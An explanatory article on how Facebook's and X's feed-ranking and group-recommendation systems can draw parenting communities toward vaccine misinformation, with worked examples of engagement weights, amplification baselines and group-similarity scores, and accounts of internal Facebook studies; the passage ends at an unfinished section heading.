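# How Social Media Recommendation Can Draw Parenting Communities Toward Misinformation

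## Recommendation systems and online parenting communities

A recommendation system is software that selects and orders the posts, groups, pages or accounts that a social media user sees. Every large platform runs one, and it affects which advice about feeding, sleep and vaccines reaches a new parent. Researchers disagree about whether these systems bring ordinary users closer to extreme views. Parenting communities became a prominent case when a university team mapped Facebook pages and found that mainstream parenting pages had moved closer to anti-vaccine and conspiracy pages during 2020. George Washington University announced the result in *Online Parenting Communities Pulled Closer to Extreme Groups Spreading Misinformation* (2022).

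A hypothetical mother of a five-month-old follows a Facebook page about starting solid food and comments on a post about iron in purées. Over the next week, more posts about iron, and then about additives in baby food, appear near the top of her feed. Facebook recommends a group about natural living, and she joins, mostly for the recipes. Later, a member who has given her good advice before shares a post from an anti-vaccine page, and she reads it.

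She got there by three routes. Feed ranking showed her the material on additives, and a recommendation led her to the group. The anti-vaccine post then reached her through a link between communities that a person had made by hand. Facebook pages can also be linked. The people who run one page can have it "like" another, and the second page's posts can then reach the first page's followers. The routes need separate treatment because a remedy for one may not affect the others. For example, reordering the feed does not stop a member from copying a post into a group.

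The first two routes have started to merge, because Facebook now fills much of the feed with posts from sources the user never chose. The Cryptonomist, summarising Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021, put recommended posts at 10.7% of US Feed views. For the second quarter of 2026, Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) puts them at 36.6%, against 20.2% for friends' posts and 14.6% for posts from groups the user had joined. Meta still introduces the table by calling posts from friends and joined groups "by far, the most common experience", though the two add up to only 34.8%. The categories are a little rough because they can overlap, as when a friend posts in a group. According to the report's companion guide, Meta counts each view once, under the first category that fits, starting with recommended content.

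### How the software chooses

Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description that the company updated in June 2026, explains how Facebook selects and ranks posts from sources a user already follows. The software gathers everything that the mother's friends, pages and groups have shared, except posts flagged for breaking Facebook's rules. A lightweight model narrows these to about 500, using signals such as who wrote each post and how she has responded to that person's posts before. Other models predict how she will respond to each remaining post, such as whether she will scroll past it, click a link and stay on the linked site, or open the list of people who liked it. The software combines the predictions into one score per post and sorts the posts by score, with some adjustment so that she does not get several videos in a row.

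When a parent comments on a post about iron or skips past other posts, the recommendation system uses those reactions to decide what to show her next. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains why platforms rely on such reactions. A company may want contented users who come back for years, but it has no good way to measure how much one post contributes to that. It can immediately measure whether she commented. Engagement-based ranking orders posts by the predicted chance of such responses, and platforms give some responses more weight than others.

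A second system handles posts from pages and groups she does not follow. It applies much the same steps to a portion of Facebook's public content. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists how likely she is to join a group as one of the system's predictions. The signals for that prediction include how many groups she already belongs to and how many pages she has liked in the past week.

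None of the predictions that Meta lists for either system concerns whether a post is true. Meta handles accuracy separately, by removing some posts and reducing the distribution of others. A post's position matters a good deal even when the software removes nothing, because most people never reach the bottom of their feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites Instagram's report that its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds in 2016.

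### Amplified compared with what?

People often say that algorithms "amplify" misinformation. Amplification is the extra exposure that content gets from an algorithm compared with a stated baseline:

amplification = views under the platform's ranking ÷ views under the baseline

A value above 1 means that the ranking increased exposure, and a value below 1 means that it reduced it. In an invented example, the mother sees 100 posts in a week, and 6 of them contain false health claims.

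| Baseline | False posts per 100 under the baseline | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Posts from accounts she follows, newest first | 4 | 1.5 |
| The platform's ranking a year earlier | 8 | 0.75 |
| Public posts drawn at random | 1 | 6 |
| Posts she reacted to in the past | 10 | 0.6 |

The same six posts can make the algorithm appear either to cause the problem or to mildly correct it, depending on the row. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* defines amplification by comparing content's reach with what it would have been under a "neutral baseline", but Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) argue in *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?* that no such baseline exists. A chronological feed, the usual candidate, rewards accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. On Facebook, it is also unclear whether such a feed should include every post from every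 group a user has joined, or posts that the user's friends have commented on. Twitter allowed an unusually clean comparison because it kept 1% of its users on a chronological timeline when it introduced ranking in 2016. Researchers could divide the reach of politicians' tweets in the ranked group by their reach in the chronological group, but outsiders rarely have access to a control group like that.

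*Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) used a method close to the one in the last row of the table. It compared recommendation lists with each user's own history, counting items that carried warnings for things like blood and gore. A plain list of the most popular items amplified these items most on one dataset, and a random list did on the other. The personalised systems amplified them least on both, showing users fewer than their histories contained. This finding challenges the assumption that personalisation is the problem. But gore is a matter of taste in a way that a false claim about measles is not. A user's history may also be partly the product of earlier recommendations, and comparing new recommendations with it would then hide the effect of the earlier ones.

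Whatever baseline researchers choose, they cannot tell from high view counts alone whether the ranking favours false posts or users simply react to them more. *Making Amplification Measurable* (2023) therefore proposes counting only the change in views that comes from swapping one algorithm for another while users' behaviour stays the same. But people adapt to a new feed, in some experiments over three to six months, and publishers change what they post, so measurements taken after two weeks and after a year can differ even if both are correct.

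### Pages, groups and misinformation

A Facebook page usually belongs to a business, creator, media outlet or other public entity, which uses it to post to followers. In a group, members post to one another. Groups are either public or private, as Davis (2019) explains in *Making Groups Privacy Settings Easier to Understand*. Anyone can see a public group's members and posts, but only members can see those of a private group. A private group can also be hidden from outsiders' searches.

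Researchers can map the links between pages because an outsider can read a page and record which other pages it likes. They cannot do this for private groups, where many parents ask their questions, so their maps show only the publicly visible part of these communities.

In the George Washington University work, "extreme" describes anti-vaccine communities and communities built around conspiracy theories about subjects such as fluoride, chemtrails and 5G. The term does not refer to violence. A group about herbal remedies or natural living is not extreme by this standard, even if it is close to some that are.

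Misinformation means false or misleading claims, though one review of health research found 75 definitions of it and related terms. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) defines misinformation about science as information that "asserts or implies" something inconsistent with the weight of accepted scientific evidence at the time. This definition does not depend on intent, which suits parenting groups, where people mostly pass on what worries them. It also excludes disagreements about values, such as a mother saying she would accept a small risk that her doctor would not.

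The word "implies" is there because a literally true statement can mislead. The Academies' example is a 2022 Washington Post headline that vaccinated people now made up a majority of Covid deaths. This was true, because most of the people at highest risk had been vaccinated by then. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 frail patients are vaccinated, and that the disease kills 1% of the vaccinated and 5% of the unvaccinated. Nine vaccinated and five unvaccinated patients die, so nearly two thirds of the dead were vaccinated, even though the vaccine cut the risk of death by four fifths. A fact-checker who tested only the headline's literal claim would have to pass it, but anti-vaccine communities circulated it widely as though it showed that the vaccines did not work.

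### Why parents ask one another

Interviews with mothers suggest that they rely on Facebook groups for practical reasons, not simply out of credulity. For *Mothers’ Perceptions of the Internet and Social Media*, Moon, Mathews and colleagues (2019) spoke to 28 mothers of infants around Washington DC, who valued quick answers and the chance to ask embarrassing questions anonymously. One had called her doctor's office so often that the staff answered with "Hi again", and she felt she was wearing out the nurses. Another described a woman who asked a mothers' group for help with breastfeeding four hours after giving birth and got about a dozen replies right away.

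Official advice can also leave out what a parent needs to know. *Facebook Feeds and Child Feeding* describes a Thai mother whose government handbook told her to give her child half an egg and a teaspoon of oil, but she didn't know what to do with them. Members of a Facebook group gave her step-by-step recipes.

Some parents also trust the experience of other parents. One mother in *Infant and young child feeding practices and the factors that influence them* wanted to hear from another mother who had given her baby the recommended dose of Tylenol before giving it to her own. *Expectant and New Mothers’ Use of Facebook Private Groups* (2026) drew on interviews with 22 people on a US nutrition programme for low-income families. One participant said, "if 100 moms tell me this works, I'm willing to try it". Participants also found private groups politer and less judgmental, and liked that someone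 vetted the members.

These studies cannot establish how common such attitudes are, because the samples are small and the last study recruited people to help design an education programme for private Facebook groups. They do show the weakness of trusting what most members say. A hundred mothers are a decent guide to which bottle leaks, but a poor one to a rare side effect, because most of them will never have seen it. The majority view can also change when the membership does. Moon and colleagues noticed that mothers warned one another about unreliable websites but voiced no such concern about social media.

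Volunteer moderators are often the ones who try to prevent such a change in a group. In 2020 a reporter for the magazine Mother Jones interviewed moderators of local mothers' groups in several parts of the United States, with roughly 10,000 to 40,000 members each. Katy Strang, who ran one in Camarillo, California, had needed to remove posts only occasionally before March of that year. By the time of the interview she was removing 30 to 50 a week. Members pasted their removed posts as comments under unrelated questions, such as a request for a good dentist. A moderator in Florida often could not tell which posts crossed a line. When members planned a "Save the Children" rally and some meant to bring signs promoting QAnon, a conspiracy theory about child-trafficking elites, she left the post up but turned off the comments. Every moderator interviewed knew of mothers who had quit their group.

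The reporter was looking for groups in trouble during the first year of a pandemic, so the numbers are weak evidence about parenting groups in general. Many of the posts had started in smaller private groups of like-minded people, and members then brought them into the parenting groups. Members could do this without ranking software, although it may have helped them find the smaller groups.

Moderators can also steer parenting groups away from misinformation. Kate Bilowitz of Oakland looked for vaccine information on Facebook after giving birth in 2015 and joined a group whose moderators opposed vaccines. They threw her out, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What marketers can learn from a group of moms leading vaccine discourse*. She and some other mothers then founded Vaccine Talk, a private group that required anyone making a claim to provide a citation within 24 hours if asked.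 It had nearly 70,000 members by August 2021. Bilowitz complained that Facebook's software often misclassified useful discussions as misinformation and deleted them, according to a Washington Post report excerpted in Hot Air's *A group of moms on Facebook built an island* (2021).

### Algorithm, persuaders and choice

Organised activists also try to reach parents like the mother in the example. DiResta (2018), in *Of Virality and Viruses*, described anti-vaccine activists who bought Facebook adverts aimed at new parents and pregnant women. She also reported that Facebook's recommendation engine was promoting anti-vaccine groups at the time. DiResta had co-founded a pro-vaccine campaign, Vaccinate California, and wrote as an opponent of the movement, but her account makes it hard to blame the software alone, because activists had learned to use every feature the platform offered.

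The central question is how much the algorithm, organised persuaders and parents' own choices each contribute to parents' movement toward extreme communities. These contributions can't be split into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose Facebook invites 10 in every 100 mothers to an anti-vaccine group and a fifth of them accept, so that 2 in 100 join. Neither would have joined without the invitation, and neither would have joined if she had been unwilling to accept, so the invitations and the mothers' willingness each account for all of the joining. Researchers can instead ask how far the number would fall if one cause changed by a given amount and the others stayed the same.

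*The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) compared two sets of simulated users. One set picked at random from the software's recommendations, much as the artificial accounts in many audits do. The other chose according to its own tastes. If the two sets end up seeing different things, an audit that clicks indiscriminately measures what the software offers, most of which a real mother may turn down.

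## How ranking by predicted engagement rewards divisive posts

Meta describes only in words how its software combines its predictions about a user into one score per post. X (2026), the company that runs the former Twitter, gives the formula in documentation dated 15 May 2026:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

P(action) is the predicted probability that this user will take a particular action on this post, such as liking it or replying to it. The weight is the number of points the company gives that action. Σ means that the software adds up the results after multiplying each probability by its weight. The documentation lists 15 actions. Liking and reposting have positive weights, while blocking, muting and reporting have negative ones, so a post that would probably annoy the user loses points.

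A model learns the probabilities from people's past behaviour, but the company chooses the weights. Changing a weight can reorder a feed even if the posts and users stay the same. Suppose the mother from the earlier example could see either of two posts about infant vaccines at the top of her feed. In one, a nurse explains which vaccines are due at six months and what to do about a sore leg. In the other, a woman writes that her son screamed all night after his vaccines and asks what the doctors are hiding. The table uses made-up probabilities.

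| | Nurse's post | Alarming post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 12% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of a share | 2% | 2% |
| Score if a like earns 1, a comment 1 and a share 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Score if a like earns 1, a comment 15 and a share 5 | 0.37 | 0.75 |

With the higher comment weight, the nurse's post scores (0.12 × 1) + (0.01 × 15) + (0.02 × 5) = 0.37. The alarming post scores about twice as much, and four fifths of its score comes from the 4% chance of a comment. The alarming post ranks above the nurse's once a comment is worth more than about 2.3 likes.

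The formula doesn't account for why someone comments. If the software predicts that the mother will write a furious correction, the post rises in her feed as much as it would if the predicted comment were one of agreement.

### Facebook's 2018 change

A comment weight of 15 is realistic. In January 2018, Facebook gave a text comment 15 to 30 points depending on its length, a reshare 5 and a like 1, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of internal company documents that became public in 2021. Single-character comments earned nothing.

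Facebook adopted this scheme because people had begun interacting less. CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes internal charts of the decline and a plan the company drew up quickly in December 2017. Facebook would rank posts by a new metric, "meaningful social interactions", which gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations. The score also depended on how the commenter knew the person who had posted. Gizmodo recounts that chief executive Mark Zuckerberg publicly presented the change as a way to put personal connections first. Both explanations can be true, since a company might reasonably hope that getting friends to talk to each other would also reverse the decline in interactions.

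Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to KEYT, and used the answers to adjust how much weight its ranking gave to different relationships. People cared more about whom they were interacting with than about whether the interaction was a comment or a share. But the survey question did not cover whether they wanted more of the kind of post that provoked the feedback, and a person can find a friend's comment meaningful without wanting more such posts.

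Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported that from 2017 Facebook treated an emoji reaction as five times as valuable as a like. The weight was the same for "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry", whatever the person meant by it. Canal Meio gives the example of a conspiracy theory that could rise in the feed because many people had laughed at it. Facebook's spokesperson replied that the company had tested several versions of the system before launch and done significant research.

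Publishers noticed the new weights within months. The Wall Street Journal (2021) quoted a 2018 email in which Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about the success of a post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The post drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. Under the January 2018 weights, the comments would have earned at least 240,000 points if they were ordinary text, compared with 65,000 for the shares. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals were struggling. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic, so Peretti had reason to complain about any change that lost him readers.

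Nieman Lab (2021) describes a 2019 report with similar findings. It found that articles about abortion, religion and guns had risen after the change, and that "angry" was the most common reaction on many pages. This before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the effect of the weights, because the news and the publishers also changed over the same period.

Facebook later undid parts of the scheme. *How Facebook Fills the Feed* notes that health and civic information may have counted for less from spring 2020, and that by September 2020 a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points. Facebook eventually cut the value of the angry reaction to zero, which had no effect on engagement, according to *Facebook prioritized ‘angry’ emoji reaction posts in news feeds*, a blogger's summary of Merril and Oremus's article. But Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* repeats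 the Journal's finding that Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because he feared they would reduce engagement.

The worked example above fits Facebook as it was between early 2018 and early 2020. After that, Facebook may have begun to treat posts such as those about infant vaccines differently, but the public has no full record of any changes.

### The weights that X has published

X now discloses more about its ranking than Facebook ever has. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that X released its current ranking code in January 2026. The release apparently left out the weights, as the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* pointed out. X published the weights on 13 August 2026. Under these weights, copying a link to a post counted 40 times as much as liking it, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*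 (2026). In an interview excerpted on Slashdot, X's head of product said outsiders can also run the ranking model themselves.

X keeps changing the numbers. Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, listed these values in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* in early December 2026. The last column shows each value divided by the value of a like.

| Predicted action | Points | Equivalent in likes |
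|---|---|---|
| Reply between two people who follow each other | 20 | 28 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 28 |
| Sending the post to a friend | 5 | 7 |
| Following the author | 4 | 6 |
| Like | 0.708 | 1 |
| Click | 0.274 | 0.4 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 | −44 |
| "Not interested" | −55.72 | −79 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 | −83 |
| Reporting the post | −234 | −331 |

The company has long given conversation a heavy weight. When Twitter first published some of its code in 2023, a reply was worth 27 retweets and a like was worth half a retweet, according to Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, so one reply was worth 54 likes. The penalties are not new either. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted at the time that the 2023 formula gave negative feedback a high weight, and welcomed this because users could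 improve their feeds by telling the software what they disliked.

X may soon give more weight to how long people spend reading posts. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026), it is developing models that better predict viewing time and whether someone finishes reading a post. That would give the nurse's advice some boost in the ranking when parents read it to the end without commenting. It would also boost the story of the screaming baby, which people may be just as likely to finish.

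Even a complete list of weights is only half of the formula. The other half is the probabilities, which depend on what millions of people tend to do, so researchers have to look at real feeds to find out which posts rank highest.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared personalised timelines with the newest tweets from followed accounts for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's personalised timeline while hiding the page from them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about both sets of tweets, shuffled together. They said how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed, how the tweet made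 them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said whether it attacked the side they opposed.

Both sets of tweets depended on the same list of followed accounts, and the chronological set showed what that list would produce without ranking. So if the ranked set was angrier, the difference can't be explained simply by the user following angry people.

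The table gives the difference between personalised and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger that the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

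The personalised tweets also made people feel worse about the political side they opposed, by 0.17 standard deviations. Milli and colleagues had expected readers to feel happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform would want people to leave in a good mood and come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The pattern was similar when GPT-4, an AI model, rated the tweets instead.

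The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether users prefer the personalised timeline. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with it, so their behaviour indicated that they did. When asked, they said they liked its tweets only slightly more overall, and liked its political tweets less, than those they would have seen in chronological order.

The researchers then built a third timeline from the same 20 or so tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and showed the ten with the highest scores. This timeline was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the personalised one. But almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. This is discouraging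 for parenting communities, because a mother who distrusts vaccines might sincerely ask for more posts that agree with her. The researchers got better results when they broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, which greatly reduced hostile content without crowding out tweets from the other side.

The audit is limited because its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, 20 tweets is a very small pool to choose from, and X has since replaced the ranking model. The results support the claim that this kind of ranking favours anger and hostility, but they don't show whether it favours false claims about vaccines, because nobody rated the tweets for accuracy.

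More recent work on X has found a similar gap between what people engage with and what they care about. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to appear in the personalised feed than posts that matched them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this to users being more likely to engage with content they disagreed with. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feeds sorted by, and the new order did not correlate with the old one.

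A platform may show a mother anti-vaccine posts because she argues with them, not because she is coming to agree with them. In that case she sees a lot of misinformation and believes none of it, but each of her rebuttals is also a comment, which the platform can count in the post's favour when ranking posts for other users.

Researchers have seen the pattern on Bluesky, a smaller rival, as well as on Twitter and X. Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* reports that a team tested an engagement-based algorithm on Bluesky before and after the 2024 US election and found that it amplified moral, emotional and toxic posts.

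### What the people who post learn

All these studies treat the supply of posts as fixed and measure which ones the software picks. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have concentrated on whether ranking changes readers and neglected how it affects writers. People who write posts can see which ones do well, so they learn which messages ranking rewards, and the stock of posts available to everybody gradually changes. This would explain how experiments can find that a different feed barely changes people's attitudes over a few months while the information around them still gets worse.

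Ranking by predicted engagement could quickly make alarming posts more common. Suppose that 10% of the vaccine posts in a parenting network are alarming, that ranking gives each of them twice as many views as a calm one, and that people write next month's posts in proportion to the views each kind got this month. The ratio of alarming to calm posts then doubles every month, from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9 and 8:9. After three months, 47% of the posts are alarming. Real parents also post for reasons other than views, so the change would be slower, but it would go in the same direction as long as some of them respond to attention.

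As this went on, the algorithm's measured effect would shrink even though people were seeing more alarming posts. In the first month, alarming posts make up 10% of what a chronological feed would show and 18% of what people see, an amplification of 1.8. Three months later they make up 47% and 64%, so amplification has fallen to 1.4. Most of the harm is now in the chronological baseline, so the comparison misses it. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that their own audit has this problem, because the chronological tweets came from people who had already spent years learning what Twitter's ranking rewarded. The participants had probably also found some of the accounts they followed through the ranked feed.

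Some evidence suggests that people learn this way. Ceylan and Wood (2026) conclude in *From likes to trusts* that social media users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts get likes even when they are inaccurate. Almost all users in their studies said they valued accurate information, so the posts they shared did not simply reflect a preference for false information.

The Facebook documents include complaints from people who post professionally. In a 2019 internal report, Facebook's researchers wrote that political parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India had complained that the 2018 change "forced them to skew negative", according to Newser. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content", and that junk science, disturbing news and gross pictures went viral. These complaints carry some weight because such admissions are unusual and several parties on two continents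 described the same pressure, although parties and publishers have an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their own worst work. This is not direct evidence about parents, most of whom post for a much smaller audience and have no traffic targets.

X now publishes its weights, which lets researchers check the formula but also lets creators, including activists, write for it without trial and error. Mick's thread is mostly a guide for creators, with lists of what the algorithm "likes" and "doesn't like". According to Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, X also gives people who have posted at least ten times in the past month a tool that shows how the ranking system has treated their posts and account.

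### Harmless posts and quality signals

A post can rank highly under this formula without being angry. At Facebook's 2018 weights, the dozen or so replies that one new mother got when she asked a group about breastfeeding would have counted for roughly 180 likes or more. A company that cut the comment weight to demote the alarming vaccine post would also demote her question, and questions like hers are much of the reason parents use these communities. Because engagement-based ranking favours whatever people respond to, how much harm it does in a parenting network depends on what parents there respond to, which an audit of political tweets cannot show.

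Platforms also add signals that work against bait. According to Mick, X labels posts that fish for replies and describes the label as excluding predicted replies from the post's ranking, though Mick could not confirm that this rule was already active. Posts that X has labelled as insulting no longer reach the personalised feeds of people who don't follow the author. X has also written, but not switched on, a 70% cut for strangers' posts that get unusually many reposts or link clicks for their number of likes.

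The penalty for "not interested" can reverse the ranking in the worked example. Suppose that the mother and the two people who wrote the posts all follow one another. At X's December weights, and with the same probabilities, the alarming post leads by about 0.55 points because of the replies it is likely to get. If the mother's predicted chance of clicking "not interested" is one percentage point higher for the alarming post, that post loses 0.56 points and drops below the nurse's.

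These signals apply to one post at a time. X's model scores each post without regard to the posts around it, and a later step lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly. Ten alarming posts by ten different women would therefore count as varied. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) instead judged their news feed as a whole, including whether its perspectives were balanced.

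The "not interested" penalty has another weakness, which matters more for anti-vaccine content. Like the reward, it depends on predictions about each user. A mother who already enjoys posts that question vaccines will rarely click "not interested" on one, so the software barely lowers the scores of such posts in her feed. It lowers them most for parents who would have dismissed the posts anyway.

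## How platforms suggest groups, pages and accounts to parents

When a mother joins a group, the ranking software can choose from that group's new posts every day until she leaves, so accepting one suggestion can affect her feed for years. Facebook suggests groups and pages in boxes like "Groups you should join" and "Pages you may like", and it also places "Suggested for you" posts in her feed, as Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* explains.

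Recommendation software picks out groups, pages and accounts a parent might like based on which other groups her fellow group members have joined, what her friends are doing, and what she has shown an interest in. It then predicts how likely she is to accept each suggestion and shows her the ones with the highest scores.

### Shared membership

Suggestions from shared membership work like an online shop's list of what other customers also bought. Meta's public descriptions don't give a formula for this, but a common measure of how closely two groups are related is:

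similarity = members in both groups ÷ √(members of one × members of the other)

The result is 1 if the groups have exactly the same members and 0 if they share none. Suppose a mother joins a natural-birth group with 200 members to read about water births. The table compares that group with three others in the same invented town.

| Group | Members | Also in the natural-birth group | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
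| Baby sleep | 1,000 | 50 | 0.11 |
| Cloth nappies | 150 | 30 | 0.17 |
| Anti-vaccine | 100 | 40 | 0.28 |

The software suggests the anti-vaccine group to her because that group has the highest score. It calculates the scores only from membership lists and has no rule about vaccines. She gets the suggestion because 40 people in the natural-birth group, a fifth of its members, have also joined the anti-vaccine group.

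The baby sleep group shares more members with the natural-birth group but scores lower because the formula divides by group size. Without this correction, the software would keep recommending the biggest local groups to everyone. But the correction favours small groups whose members all come from the same few places, as is often the case with fringe groups.

The suggestions also increase the similarity they are based on. If the software suggests the anti-vaccine group to the 160 natural-birth members who aren't in it, and 16 of them join, the similarity between the two groups rises from 0.28 to 0.37.

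Activists can create such a link by joining the other group. If only 5 of the 100 anti-vaccine members had belonged to the natural-birth group, the similarity would have been 0.04 and the anti-vaccine group would have ranked last. If 35 more then joined the natural-birth group to look for recruits, the similarity would rise to 0.26 and the anti-vaccine group would rank first. DiResta, who had described how activists used Facebook's advertising tools, told BuzzFeed that "the groups recommendation engine is a conspiracy correlation index", according to the news site The Markup.

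### Friends, interests and busy groups

Friends' activity matters because people tend to join what their friends have joined. Friends can also send invitations. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager who leaked thousands of the company's internal documents, described how these worked on Facebook in the House January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021). For 30 days after an invitation, a group's posts could appear in the feed of someone who had not accepted it. If that person reacted to any of them, Facebook counted it as a follow. So a mother could ignore her cousin's invitation to an anti-vaccine group, write "this isn't true" under one of its posts two weeks later, and end up following the group.

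Haugen added that one person could run several accounts and invite perhaps 2,000 people a day from each. She believed the 30-day rule was still in force during the 2020 election but was not certain.

Matching people by interests is most useful when the software has little data about their friends or groups. It can represent each person and group as a long list of numbers, which it adjusts until people who behave alike have similar lists. A mother who likes pages about herbal remedies and home-made baby food then has a list similar to those of "clean living" groups, even if nobody she knows belongs to one.

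Platforms also have to judge the quality of the matching groups. According to Haugen, Facebook treated groups with a lot of engagement as higher in quality, much as it did with posts. But a busy group is not necessarily a good one. Facebook's data scientists warned that blatant misinformation and calls to violence filled most of the platform's top "civic" groups, which deal with politics and related issues, The Wall Street Journal reported. "Financially motivated Albanians" ran one of these groups, which claimed to be run by Donald Trump's fans.

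New groups posed another problem because Facebook needed time to tell whether they were safe. Haugen attended a meeting about this lag and recalled that the company rejected very aggressive action against it because slowing the growth of new groups a little would have discouraged the people who create them. She also said that until shortly before the 2020 election, the organisers of a group that Facebook had removed for violence could start another with the same name and a clean record. In September 2020, Facebook announced that it would temporarily bar such organisers from creating groups.

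Once a parent has accepted several suggestions, undoing them takes effort. Haugen described a developer who made a browser plug-in for unfollowing everything at once. Facebook threatened to sue him, and he withdrew the plug-in.

### Facebook's studies of its own suggestions

By 2016, Facebook had evidence that its suggestions were leading people to join extremist groups. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, describe an internal presentation from that year by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company. She found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, most of them private or secret, where a few extremely active users had outsized influence. According to the presentation, "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Most of that activity came from the "Groups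 You Should Join" and "Discover" features.

People often quote the 64% figure loosely. Haugen remembered it as roughly 65% of people joining neo-Nazi groups, a narrower category. The figure also doesn't mean that 64% of members would have stayed away without the suggestions, since some would have found the groups through a search or a friend. The article gives no matching figure for ordinary groups. If 64% of people joining gardening groups also came through suggestions, the tools were good at filling groups of every kind and not biased towards extremism, but they would still have brought extremist groups most of their new members.

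In 2019 a Facebook researcher tested the platform's suggestions with a sock-puppet audit, in which researchers run artificial accounts with scripted behaviour and record what the platform recommends. CBS News' *Facebook internal documents show execs knew platform spread misinformation* dates the resulting document, "Carol's Journey to QAnon", to July of that year. The invented user, "Carol Smith", was a 41-year-old conservative mother from North Carolina who liked Fox News, Christianity, Melania Trump and groups that made fun of liberals.

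NBC San Diego reported that within a day, the pages Facebook recommended to her had reached what the researcher called a "quite troubling, polarizing state". By the second day, Facebook was recommending a group linked to QAnon. After a week, her feed contained "a barrage of extreme, conspiratorial and graphic content", much of it from groups run from abroad or by people who had already broken Facebook's rules on bots.

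News reports disagree about how long Carol took to reach QAnon. NBC San Diego reported the first QAnon-linked group on day two, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) wrote that it took five days. They may have counted different things. According to the committee's interview, the study recorded implicit QAnon content first, then an explicit QAnon recommendation in less than a week.

Indiscriminate clicking weakens many such audits, but it cannot fully explain this result. Haugen said that the test accounts had no friends and followed whatever Facebook offered. But Carol turned down the QAnon group, because the researcher had decided that she was not naturally drawn to conspiracy theories, and her feed still filled up with them.

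Carol's lack of friends is a more serious weakness. A real mother's feed also contains her sister's holiday photos, and her friends' groups would have given the software other things to suggest. The study also had no second account that made different choices for comparison. When the document became public, Facebook dismissed it as "a study of a hypothetical user" and said it had since restricted group recommendations, including by no longer suggesting political groups.

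Haugen knew of three similar tests inside the company. One account showed an interest in India's Hindu nationalist party and soon saw content related to ethnic violence. Another, called Karen, began with centre-left interests. A different team had heard rumours that people interested in harmless topics such as healthy eating were getting content related to anorexia. It ran the test closest to parenting and found the same pattern. None of the four tests was about vaccines.

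Haugen thought the software was too quick to base its suggestions on the data it already had about Carol. Engineers talk about balancing exploiting, which means offering a person more of whatever she last responded to, with exploring, which means suggesting other things to see if she likes them. Carol's "Groups you should join" box soon held only political and right-leaning groups.

In 2017 and 2018, a Facebook team called Common Ground worked on ways to make the site less divisive. It considered suggesting a wider range of groups than people would normally come across. Another idea would have let the moderators of a parenting group, for example, move two members' fight about vaccinations to a temporary subgroup or limit how often people posted on the subject. The team warned that some of its proposals were "antigrowth", and it later disbanded. Rosen (2020), in *Investments to Fight Polarization*,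 replied for Facebook that Horwitz and Seetharaman had picked out a couple of rejected projects and ignored dozens of changes that the research had informed.

### The promise to stop recommending health groups

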